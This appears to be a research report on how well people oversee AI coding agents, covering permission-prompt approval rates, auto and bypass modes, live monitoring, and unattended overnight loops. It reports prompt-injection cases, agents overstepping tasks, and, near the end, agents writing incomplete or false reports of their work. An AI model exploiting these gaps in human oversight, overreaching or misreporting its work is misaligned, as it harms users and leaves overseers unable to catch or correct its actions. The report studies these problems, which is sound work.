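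None of the day's tasks required access to private information, so choosing "never" for that category would not have prevented any of them. Of the 35 people, 23 chose "ask", which was reasonable because they couldn't have known this in advance. But when the assistant asked to read their private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed.

People also approved 67% of the overreach prompts under standing rules, compared with 40% when they approved every action. The strictest people choosing "never", and so seeing no prompts, can't explain the whole gap, because the 39.6% in the table already counts everything that "never" rules blocked. Yan's recruitment doesn't seem to explain it either. Nineteen of the 35 joined later, when Yan was recruiting only for that group, but the gap was even larger, at 25 points, among the people who had been randomly assigned.

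Yan's study can't identify the cause. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

Their earlier preferences didn't reliably predict what they did either. Before the task, Yan had asked everyone how an assistant should handle eight example situations. In 56 cases, a person who had answered "never" to an example later saw a prompt for the matching overreach action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

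### Why one study found 14% and the other 60%

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50. But Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the gap between the two groups' refusal rates was there before fatigue had much time to develop.

Yan's prompts were also much easier to read. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages" at a glance, but understanding a shell command takes knowledge and effort. Sometimes, as with `npm test`, the command's text doesn't show whether running it is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common way to rebuild a project from scratch, which can be harmless in one project and harmful in another. But readability can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's commands were supposed to be clearly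 dangerous. Some testers might have understood the command if they had read it.

Anthropic's testers may not have read the prompt because they were busy coding for a study, and the prompts interrupted that work. Yan's participants had no other task. They were told that their job was "to make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant". In Parasuraman's experiment with engine gauges, people with no other task caught nearly all the failures. When Yan's participants approved every action, they spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision, which is enough time to read one sentence and think about it.

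Harmful actions were also far more common in Yan's study. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants practiced refusing regularly, while each of Anthropic's testers had one harmful action to refuse among many routine prompts.

Yan's questionnaire may also have helped. Five of its eight examples closely resembled the overreach that followed, such as an assistant reading private messages or buying an optional add-on without being asked. Among the overreach actions, only the call to the airport had no close match, and 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action let it through. Excluding the call raises that group's blocking rate from 59.6% to 67.6%. But the call was also the least alarming of the seven, so the missing example may not be why so many people allowed it.

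The two studies also measured different failures. Approving a dangerous command is a mistake, but a person may approve $12 travel insurance because they want it. Yan counted the insurance as overreach because nobody had asked for it, so some of the 40% that people approved were probably welcome.

### Changing only the prompt

A third experiment separates the effect of the prompt from most of these other differences. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests were harmful, and many looked innocent. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and ask permission to send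 it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the user knows what the file contains.

Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people in each group.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
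| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information clearly helped. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. Stating it also didn't help when the harm depended on several steps in sequence, where both groups approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

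At 33 seconds each, answering the best prompt 32 times in a 200-call task would take nearly 18 minutes, more than half as long as the agent's own 33 minutes of work. A user who refused harmless requests as often as these volunteers did would also wrongly refuse four or five of the 32. Hossain and colleagues warn that when harmful requests are rare, people will get used to the prompts and stop paying attention. So 75.8% is probably close to the best anyone could expect from a person at this kind of prompt, and a tired user would probably do worse.

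Two other studies looked at people supervising agents without a steady stream of prompts. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with agents that attackers had secretly compromised. One agent, for example, ranked job applicants after reading a CV with hidden instructions. Among participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output. Technical experts did no better than other participants. These rates are for noticing a problem rather than refusing a prompt, but a person who doesn't notice a problem has no reason to refuse.

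The other study, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), is more encouraging. In it, 22 people watched recordings of an agent using websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance with boxes already ticked, and could stop the agent whenever they disagreed with it. Compared with people who did the tasks themselves, these supervisors avoided the manipulation more often in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. When the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, they almost always examined the request, which fits the idea that people read prompts that are rare and clearly important. However, the supervisors were somewhat less aware of the manipulation than people who worked alone, and they often avoided it by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected.

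### What a decisive experiment would need

The missing experiment would follow developers for weeks as they used their own agents on their own projects. Occasionally, the harness would show a permission prompt for a harmful action that would not run even if approved, much as some companies send their staff fake phishing emails. Participants would have to agree beforehand that this might happen, without knowing when.

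The harmful requests should arise from the task, because a command unrelated to it may be easier to spot than the deletion of the wrong folder during a clean-up. Each harmful request also needs a nearly identical harmless one, so that researchers can tell people who notice danger from people who refuse at random. The harness should record how long each answer takes. It should also present the harmful requests at random times, which would settle whether the decline within a session is real.

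If harmful requests were rare, the experiment would have to be large, but it would still be feasible. Estimating a refusal rate near 14% to within five points takes about 180 harmful requests. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, people would have to answer 180,000 prompts, which would take roughly 270 people a month at 32 prompts a day. Comparing two kinds of prompt would at least double the number of answers needed, and varying how often harmful requests appear would increase it further.

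Researchers would also have to follow what happens after a refusal. If a user refuses a command to delete a folder, the agent may try a different command, and the user might approve that one. A useful measure would therefore count the harmful actions prevented rather than the refusals.

Studies of permission tools often don't report how often people stop harmful actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 16 people answered prompts under two systems. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond what the user had approved. The paper reports how often people chose "Always Allow" and which system they preferred, but not how many of the excessive requests they refused. Only three of the 16 had said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

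The companies that make harnesses could run the decisive experiment most easily, because they control the prompts and already have the users. They also sell the replacements for the prompts, so an outside group should choose the harmful requests and publish them with the results.

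## How quickly does approval turn into effective autonomy?

Approval was a weak check to begin with. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. Over months of heavy use, the share of sessions in which Claude Code users approve everything in advance roughly doubles. A change of default settings can take a whole population of users off manual approval almost overnight, as Anthropic's did in August 2026. By a rough estimate, people answering prompts stopped about 10% of agents' harmful actions in mid-2026, and perhaps 4% late in a long session.

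### Within a session

An agent that prompted as often as Kiro and took ten seconds per tool call would reach fifty prompts after about 53 minutes of work. At the lower rate that Trębacz and colleagues measured for Codex inside OpenAI, it would take nearly two hours.

Most sessions are much shorter than that. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message set off about ten actions. Forty actions would produce about six prompts at Kiro's rate, so the typical session ends long before the point where the testers had nearly stopped refusing.

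Inattention to prompts may still build up over several short sessions in a day. In the brain-scanner experiment by Vance and colleagues, attention to warnings recovered only partly overnight. Nobody has tested whether a user who closes one session and opens another starts paying attention again.

### Over a user's first months

The best evidence on experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, the service other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could examine only individual tool calls in the API. The findings about experience come only from interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

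Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. That share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

The right-hand end of the curve describes some of the product's heaviest users, since few people reach 750 sessions in their first months. Someone who signed up on the first eligible day and reached that number by the day of publication would have averaged almost five sessions a day. A hobbyist who opens five sessions a week would need nearly three years.

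The curve could also rise without anyone changing their habits, because it compares users by the number of sessions they have reached. Suppose 20% of newcomers always auto-approve and the other 80% never do. If the first group were about 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they would make up 40% of the users who got there. Such a difference is plausible, since a person who leaves agents running can open more sessions than one who has to answer every prompt. The published curve doesn't follow the same users over time, which would show how much of the rise is a change of habit.

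Another explanation, which Anthropic mentions, is that some users may have wanted more freedom all along but taken a while to change the settings, since Claude Code then required manual approval by default. The study also covers a single company's products, mostly used for programming, in the months before auto mode existed.

### Across all users

In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had a hand-made shell allow rule, a type of standing permission. Anthropic reported that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. That pace can't last, because it would bring the share to 100% in about a year.

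The share of users with allow rules grew partly because a rule stays in place until the user deletes it. Someone who made one in irritation in March still counts in June. New users start without rules and pull the share down, so growth among people who kept using the product may have been faster than overall growth. The share counts users with narrow rules as well as broad ones, so it doesn't measure how quickly users handed over full control.

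Product defaults can move people much faster. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August, users who had never thought about permissions went from answering prompts to rarely seeing one. This shift didn't require them to be tired, impatient or trusting.

Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex's Auto-review mode interrupted users at OpenAI three times in 10,000 actions, where manual approval would have interrupted them 720 times. By the end of April, about a week after the public release, Auto-review accounted for a majority of the Codex desktop app's use inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed.

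An automated reviewer may well stop more harmful actions than the person did, but the person then contributes almost nothing because hardly any decisions reach them. Allow rules also became a worse measure of lost oversight after August, because auto mode suspends the broadest ones.

### How many harmful actions does the user stop?

A user can refuse a harmful action only if a prompt appears, so:

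share stopped = chance that a prompt appears × chance that the user refuses

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which leaves 75% with prompts. If users in those sessions refused at the paid testers' average rate of 13.6%, the share stopped across all sessions would be 0.75 × 0.136, or about 10%. At the testers' late-session rate of 5%, it would be about 4%.

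Allow rules reduce both numbers. Nobody has published how often a harmful command matches one, so the table tries three possibilities.

| Harmful actions in manual sessions that match an allow rule | Stopped at the early-session refusal rate (17%) | Stopped at the average rate (13.6%) | Stopped at the late-session rate (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| A quarter | 9.6% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
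| Half | 6.4% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

The estimate needs several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- Harmful actions are equally common in sessions with and without prompts.
- Users stay in the mode in which a session began.
- Every harmful action in a manual session produces a prompt unless an allow rule covers it. In practice, Claude Code reads files in the project folder without asking.
- Real users refuse as often as the testers did, whatever the harmful action looks like.
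- A refusal ends the matter, and the agent doesn't reach the same result by another command that the user approves.
- Nothing else intervenes. The estimate leaves out sandboxes, deny rules, automated reviewers and anything the user stops by interrupting the agent.

Bypass sessions could easily be riskier or safer than the rest. They may contain more actions, and so more chances for harm, because the agent doesn't wait for approval. If they produced three times as many harmful actions per session, only half of all harmful actions would occur where a prompt could appear, and users would stop 6.8% of the total. But people may use bypass mode mainly in containers or on projects they wouldn't mind losing. If bypass sessions produced a third as many harmful actions, users would stop 12.2% of the total.

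The refusal rate matters more than how many people use bypass mode. If every bypass user went back to manual mode, the share stopped would rise only from 10.2% to 13.6%. If users refused about 60% of the time, as Yan's participants did when they had to approve every errand, the share would be about 45% even with a quarter of sessions in bypass mode. So persuading people to leave bypass mode would achieve little unless the prompts also worked better.

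The same formula can be used to roughly compare the effects of experience and fatigue. A new user who auto-approves everything in 20% of sessions and refuses 17% of harmful actions in the rest stops about 14% of harmful actions overall. At 750 sessions, a user who auto-approves everything in 40% of sessions and has the same refusal rate in the rest stops about 10%. If the new user answers 50 prompts in one sitting, the share stopped falls to 4%. This comparison assumes that new and experienced users read prompts equally well, which nobody has measured, but it suggests that an hour or so of prompts can reduce protection more than months of increasing auto-approval.

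### Approving or monitoring?

The estimate may understate users' control because it doesn't count watching the agent and interrupting it, which Anthropic thinks is how experienced users supervise. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight requires only "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Anthropic therefore advises policymakers against requiring human approval of every action, saying this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

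Both rates rise with experience, which is evidence for this view. If experienced users had stopped caring, they would presumably interrupt less. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

Although interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns with experience, they may fall per action, because experienced users' turns may contain more actions. In Anthropic's later study, a message from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. If those figures applied to new and experienced users of Claude Code, interruptions would fall from about 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. The match is imperfect because the later study rated how well people understood the task, and a newcomer to Claude Code can be an expert in that sense.

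Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The reasons for interruptions are consistent with this. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Some people had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The five common reasons Anthropic lists don't include stopping a dangerous action, but they cover only about two-thirds of interruptions.

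Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve prompts without close review more often, a pattern that appeared in 48 of 77 comparisons between types of work and types of action. Only 20% of all the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so there is little sign that monitoring was replacing approval.

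Outside data also don't show interruptions rising as people delegate more. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, the share in which the agent wrote practically all of the code grew from under 20% in February to over 50% eight months later, while the interruption rate stayed about the same. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's finding, because the dataset shows change over calendar time rather than with each user's experience, and a user can let an agent write everything while still approving each command.

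Users still control the goal. Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. This division of labour is sensible for writing software, but it protects less against overreach, because an agent can delete the wrong folder while pursuing the goal the user chose.

### What can a watching person stop?

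Monitoring protects users only if they are looking, recognise the problem and interrupt before the harm is done. Often they aren't looking. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched the agent, and one had caught it looking in the wrong folder. But 11 also switched to other work during a run, and participants mostly described the agent's running record of its reasoning and actions as illegible. One non-technical user, unable to judge what the agent was doing, said "I basically trust it".

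Professional developers may watch even less. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, most of them Microsoft employees. These developers rarely monitored agents in real time and at most glanced at the logs. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. The researchers suspect that the developers skipped monitoring because they gave agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards. Checking afterwards is a reasonable way to catch bad code, but it can't stop an agent from running a bad command.

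Checking an agent's work closely doesn't guarantee catching its mistakes either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checking a computer-use agent missed small but important errors when they saw a long list of its steps with summaries in between. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. They readily spotted faults that made the checks fail, but often missed the others while feeling highly confident. These were faults in code rather than harmful actions, but the same pattern would make monitoring less reliable, because a command that quietly uploads a file doesn't produce an error message.

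A user who only watches an agent has very little time to step in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and about 20 seconds in the data of Baumann and colleagues. Hossain's volunteers took a median of 33 seconds to decide on a single request when the prompt explained its consequences. A watching user would have to keep up while the agent carried out several actions, and anything they spotted would probably have run already. By contrast, a permission prompt holds the action until the user answers, however long that takes.

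A user has time to step in when harm builds up over many steps. For example, someone who sees an agent working in the wrong folder can stop it before it finishes. Even then, developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one said they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A single command that wipes a folder or sends a password to a stranger leaves no time to step in.

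How much this matters depends on how many of an agent's actions can be reversed. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is the strongest evidence for monitoring agents instead of approving each action, because a user who notices a mistake late can usually still repair it if the action was reversible. Edits to files under version control are easy to undo, so approving them one by one adds little protection.

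But even at 0.8%, irreversible actions add up. If the rate held for a 200-call task, the task would have 1.6 irreversible actions on average and an 80% chance of at least one (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰). A user who ran one such task on each of 250 days would see about 400 a year. Most would be actions the user wanted, and the true rate for coding on a home computer could be higher or lower. A model classified each call from its context, and Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from tests. Still, someone or something has to decide on irreversible actions before they happen. Even in the announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

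Monitoring would have to be quite effective to change the overall estimate. If prompts stop 10.2% of harmful actions, users watching the agent would need to catch 44% of the rest in time to bring the total stopped to half. No study has measured how often users do this. In the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues on compromised agents, 8.6% of people who had seen only a general disclaimer noticed anything odd. Even if all of them had interrupted in time, the total would be only about 18%.

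### Fatigue or earned trust?

People who stop approving each action may be tired of the prompts, or they may have learned that the agent is usually right. Either reason would lead them to choose the same setting, producing the same rise in auto-approval over 750 sessions.

Some evidence is consistent with users intervening less because the agent has earned their trust. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They had good reason to step in less, since their success rate on their most difficult Claude Code tasks doubled over the same period. Anthropic presents this fall as a sign that users can safely grant more autonomy, but it presents more interruptions among its customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both could be true, since the groups and the measures differ. But if both a rise and a fall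 can be read as signs of healthy oversight, frequency alone can't show that oversight is healthy.

Asking people doesn't settle whether they stopped checking out of trust or inattention, because the two can happen at once. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues used to check the system's work, then said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". Another knew they weren't checking and called it a problem of discipline. A third said that when busy they might not realise they had stopped thinking.

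The two explanations make different predictions. Fatigue should ease after a break, whereas trust should last through one, drop after the agent makes a serious mistake, and vary with how well the agent does each kind of work. Makers of harnesses could check in their logs whether a break matters by comparing how quickly users approve the last prompt on a Friday and the first on a Monday. They couldn't do this for people in bypass mode, who have no prompts to answer.

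## What happens when agents run overnight or in loops?

An agent left alone overnight can have several finished pieces of code ready by morning, but it can also break the project or spend hours rewriting the same function. Long runs give rare mistakes more chances to happen. If an agent had a 0.5% chance of overreaching each time it went through its instructions, the chance of it happening at least once in 60 rounds would be about 26%. In the morning, the user usually reviews the changed code and the agent's summary, which together leave out most of what the agent did.

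### One line of shell

The best-known recipe for an unattended run is the Ralph loop, named after Ralph Wiggum, a hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley published it in July 2025, according to the paper *Loop Engineering* (2026). Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives its purest form as one line:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line sends the text of a file, `PROMPT.md`, to Claude Code, waits for the agent to finish, then starts a new copy with the same text, and repeats this forever. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Huntley found that results got worse as the window filled. Restarting empties the window, but the new copy has no memory of earlier runs, so everything it needs has to be in files.

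Huntley's main example is CURSED, a programming language that he had Ralph build. The setup works like this:

1. Before any coding, Huntley discusses the requirements with the agent at length, then has it write them into a folder of specification files.
2. A plan file lists the remaining work in order of priority. In each round, the agent reads the specifications and the plan, chooses the most important item and does only that.
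3. The agent runs the tests for whatever it changed. Huntley calls this "backpressure" and recommends adding anything else that can reject bad code, such as a security scanner.
4. When the tests pass, the agent updates the plan, saves a version of the project in git and sends it to the online repository.
5. It also leaves notes for later copies, including how to run the project and why each test exists.

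The tests determine which work the agent saves, but nothing in this version stops the loop or limits its cost. Later recipes do both. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes a loop for improving a project's tests that stops when it reaches its target, achieves nothing for two rounds in a row, or reaches a maximum number of turns.

While the agent built CURSED, Huntley watched its output for bad habits and changed the instructions when he saw one. Sometimes he woke to code that didn't compile and had to either discard the work or write new prompts to rescue it. It took him a month to notice that his specification defined one keyword in two conflicting ways, which had wasted a lot of the agent's time. He expects the technique to get a new project about 90% done, and he wouldn't use it on an existing one.

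### From a shell trick to a built-in feature

Claude Code users can install the technique as a plugin, Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*. It has 196,527 listed installs, though that count doesn't show how many people use it or leave it running at night. When the agent tries to finish, the plugin stops it and gives it the same prompt again. The agent stays in one session, so it doesn't get the fresh start that Huntley's version provides.

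The makers then built similar features into their products. Claude Code gained `/loop`, which repeats a prompt at intervals, on 7 March 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Claude Code's /loop Command*. Vaughan's *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (2026) reports that Codex gained `/goal` on 30 April and that the command became generally available on 21 May. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described it as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. claude-core's *The /goal Command* dates Claude Code's `/goal` to May.

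| Method | What starts the next round | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| Ralph loop | The previous copy of the agent exits | The user stops it |
| Claude Code `/goal` | The previous turn ends | A second model judges the goal met or impossible, an error needs the user, or the user clears the goal |
| Claude Code `/loop` | A set time passes | The user stops it, or the agent decides the work is done |
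| Claude Code scheduled task | The scheduled time arrives | Each run ends by itself, but the schedule continues until the user pauses it |
| Codex `/goal` | Codex judges the goal unfinished | Codex judges it finished, meets an obstacle it can't resolve or uses up its token budget |

According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a good goal has a measurable end state, a way to prove the agent has reached it, and a list of things that must not change. One example is "all tests in `test/auth` pass and the lint step is clean" (a lint step checks code for common errors). After each turn, a small, fast model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent has met the goal. It can't run commands or open files, so it relies on what the agent has shown in the conversation. A user can add a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns", but the same model judges that from the conversation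 too. A limit enforced by the harness would be safer if the agent became confused.

Users can combine these features into a process that starts on its own. Anthropic's guide *Loop engineering* (2026), which has the same title as the paper, describes a routine that checks a chat channel for bug reports every hour and has agents fix each one, with auto mode on so that it never stops to ask permission.

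### One question can stop the night's work

An agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. at ten seconds per call would make 2,520 tool calls. At Kiro's rate, it would need about 400 permission prompts answered, and with nobody there to answer, it would stop at the first one. Anthropic warns that a scheduled task stalls on a prompt until someone opens the session and answers. Setting a goal doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't change the permission mode.

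Anthropic recommends running a new scheduled task once while watching, and choosing "always allow" at every prompt. Later runs then skip most of those prompts. This is convenient, but any approval the user gives reflexively during the trial run also applies to later runs that nobody watches. Users can review and revoke these approvals on the task's page.

Automated reviewers remove most interruptions, though perhaps not enough for a whole night. Codex's reviewer interrupted users at OpenAI three times in 10,000 actions, according to Trębacz and colleagues. At that rate, a seven-hour run of 2,520 calls would have a 53% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.9997²⁵²⁰). Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after 20 blocks in a session, and the same run would reach that limit if the reviewer blocked one call in 126. Someone who wants the run to last until morning therefore still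 has a reason to use bypass mode.

Two well-known loops used the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini starts each agent with it and tells readers to do this in a container, "not your actual machine". *RepoMirror* (2026), a summary of a hackathon experiment, gives a one-line loop with the same flag.

### How long do agents run?

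Most published figures measure single turns. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic found that the rise was smooth across model releases, so it probably reflected users' growing trust and ambition as well as better models. The figure fell somewhat from mid-January. One of Anthropic's suggested explanations is that people returned from the holidays and replaced hobby projects with narrower work tasks. If that is right, people may let agents run longer on personal projects than at work, but Anthropic didn't test this.

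A newer figure is about twice as long. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a Jellyfish Research analysis of Claude Code use at companies in spring 2026, put the 99th percentile at 27 minutes and the 99.9th at 94. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because they cover different users and Jellyfish's count includes time the agent spent waiting. One agent was counted as running for more than three hours while an automated build finished.

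Jellyfish also found that the longest turns usually had little supervision. In 83% of turns beyond the 99.9th percentile in length, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. The measure seems to depend on typing, so it would count someone who only watched the screen as barely supervising.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex use, found that about 64% of individual users never had two turns overlap during a week in June. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never did, and nearly 29% had five or more agents running at once at some point that week. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while those at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day across all their agents. That could mean about three agents running day and night or about nine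 running through an eight-hour working day, so the figure doesn't show how much happened while people slept.

All these figures capture overnight loops poorly. A Ralph loop with 60 rounds of seven minutes lasts seven hours, but a study of turns would record 60 short turns. The OpenAI paper and Anthropic's June study of Claude Code also leave out runs started by a script, though Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use is "a substantial share of activity". Nobody seems to have published how many individuals leave agents running overnight.

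The August change of default probably made runs even longer. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Some of that increase would occur even if Claude did the same work, because the new mode rarely asks questions.

### What a night produces, and what it costs

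Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. It cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. In the hackathon experiment, agents converted six projects overnight for roughly $800 and saved about 1,100 versions of the code, at about 73 cents each.

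These bills come from unusually large runs, and individuals on a flat monthly subscription are more likely to reach a usage limit than to receive such a bill. Small loops can also waste money. A prompt that `/loop` repeats every five minutes runs 96 times in eight hours, even if there is nothing new to check.

Carlini's project also had problems that a person might have noticed quickly. When the agents began compiling Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones until he added stricter checks. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by running `pkill -9 bash`, which force-quits every Bash shell it can reach. The agent was in a container, so the command did little harm, but on a personal computer it could have ended whatever else the user was running in Bash.

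Reports from smaller-scale users vary. Hellstrom, a solo developer, woke to 11 pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) already merged into the project, but called the efficiency "terrible". Hellstrom's planned fixes include stopping any agent that spends more than 30 minutes on one issue, keeping two agents from taking the same issue, and rerunning all the tests after each merge. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, quoted by Vorwerck, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests from it after it stopped at 5 a.m. Anthropic chose that story to promote auto mode, so it shows a possible result rather than a typical one.

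Vague goals seem to be a common cause of failure. mejba.me describes telling Codex to "make the rendering faster", leaving for 40 minutes and returning to find it had rewritten the same function 11 times, with no version clearly better than the last. A better goal, from Anthropic's guide, is to raise a web page's score on a performance test to 90 and stop after five tries.

Someone still has to choose the goal well, even when it is measurable. *My Outer Loop* (Cocoanetics, 2026) describes a developer who usually has two or three loops running all day on different projects, and warns that agents readily produce plausible work with almost no opinion about what is worth building. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback, because an agent with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem. A test also checks only the result, so an agent could delete a folder outside the project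 and still get a perfect score.

### Small risks over many rounds

If each round of a loop has a probability *p* of overreach, and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one case in *n* rounds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.5%, the probability over 60 rounds is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26%. The result depends heavily on *p*, and the 0.5% is only an illustration because nobody has measured the rate for overnight runs by individuals.

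| Chance of overreach per round | 10 rounds | 60 rounds | 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 26.0% | 77.8% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 70.2% | 99.8% |

At 0.5%, it takes 139 rounds before overreach becomes more likely than not.

Rounds of a real loop aren't independent, since they share the same instructions, files and passwords. Suppose one project in 200 has a badly worded prompt that causes overreach in every round, and the other 199 have none. The average rate is still 0.5% per round, but the chance of any overreach during a 60-round night is 0.5%, compared with 26% if the rounds were independent. The user with the bad prompt would have 60 cases.

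Restarting with a fresh context doesn't remove this link between rounds, because an agent can pass on a mistake through the files. Huntley's agent writes notes that every later copy reads. If a prompt injection added a line to those notes, each new copy would read the attacker's instruction at the start of its round. Huntley sensibly warns in his planning prompt that the plan file "may be incorrect", but the next copy still has to spot the error.

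If every case of overreach produced a prompt and the user refused as often as Anthropic's paid testers did, the 26% would fall only to about 23%.

A user who is present can still limit the damage after an agent oversteps. If they see the agent publish a password, they could replace it within minutes. If the same mistake happens at a random moment in an eight-hour overnight run, it will be four hours on average before the run ends and the user has any reason to look. By then, a stranger may have used the password, and dozens of later rounds may have built on the mistake.

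### What the user finds in the morning

The user typically wakes to one or more sets of code changes and a summary written by the agent. Jellyfish Research found that long turns with little supervision added a net average of about 11,800 lines, compared with about 1,000 for those with close supervision. Reading 11,800 lines at five seconds each would take more than 16 hours.

The code changes a user reviews in the morning cover only the project's tracked files, not the commands the agent ran, the files it read or the data it sent. If the agent uploaded the user's saved passwords while fixing a test, the changes would show only the repaired test. Restoring an earlier version of the project would not undo the upload.

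Saving the work can also leak access keys. Huntley's prompt has the agent add every changed file with `git add -A` and then send the changes to the online repository. If the agent has left a file of keys in the project folder and the user hasn't told git to ignore it, the agent uploads that file too.

An agent's report covers only part of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The reports mentioned about one action in 11, and someone reading only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. At that rate, the report on an average session of 61 calls would mention five or six of them.

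Much of what a summary omits is unimportant, such as the thirtieth file search. But the reports were just as incomplete when the session later needed human correction as when it didn't, so a thin summary doesn't indicate that something went wrong. When the agent departed from its stated plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more closely, which is unhelpful to someone checking for overreach, who most needs to know about those departures.

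Agents also sometimes report their work incorrectly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that it was false or unsupported. One agent reported that its change would ensure a program's database tables existed, but its code discarded the instructions for creating them. The user got the same errors after restarting the program. The study includes only cases where a user noticed the problem and objected, so it can't show how many false claims people accept.

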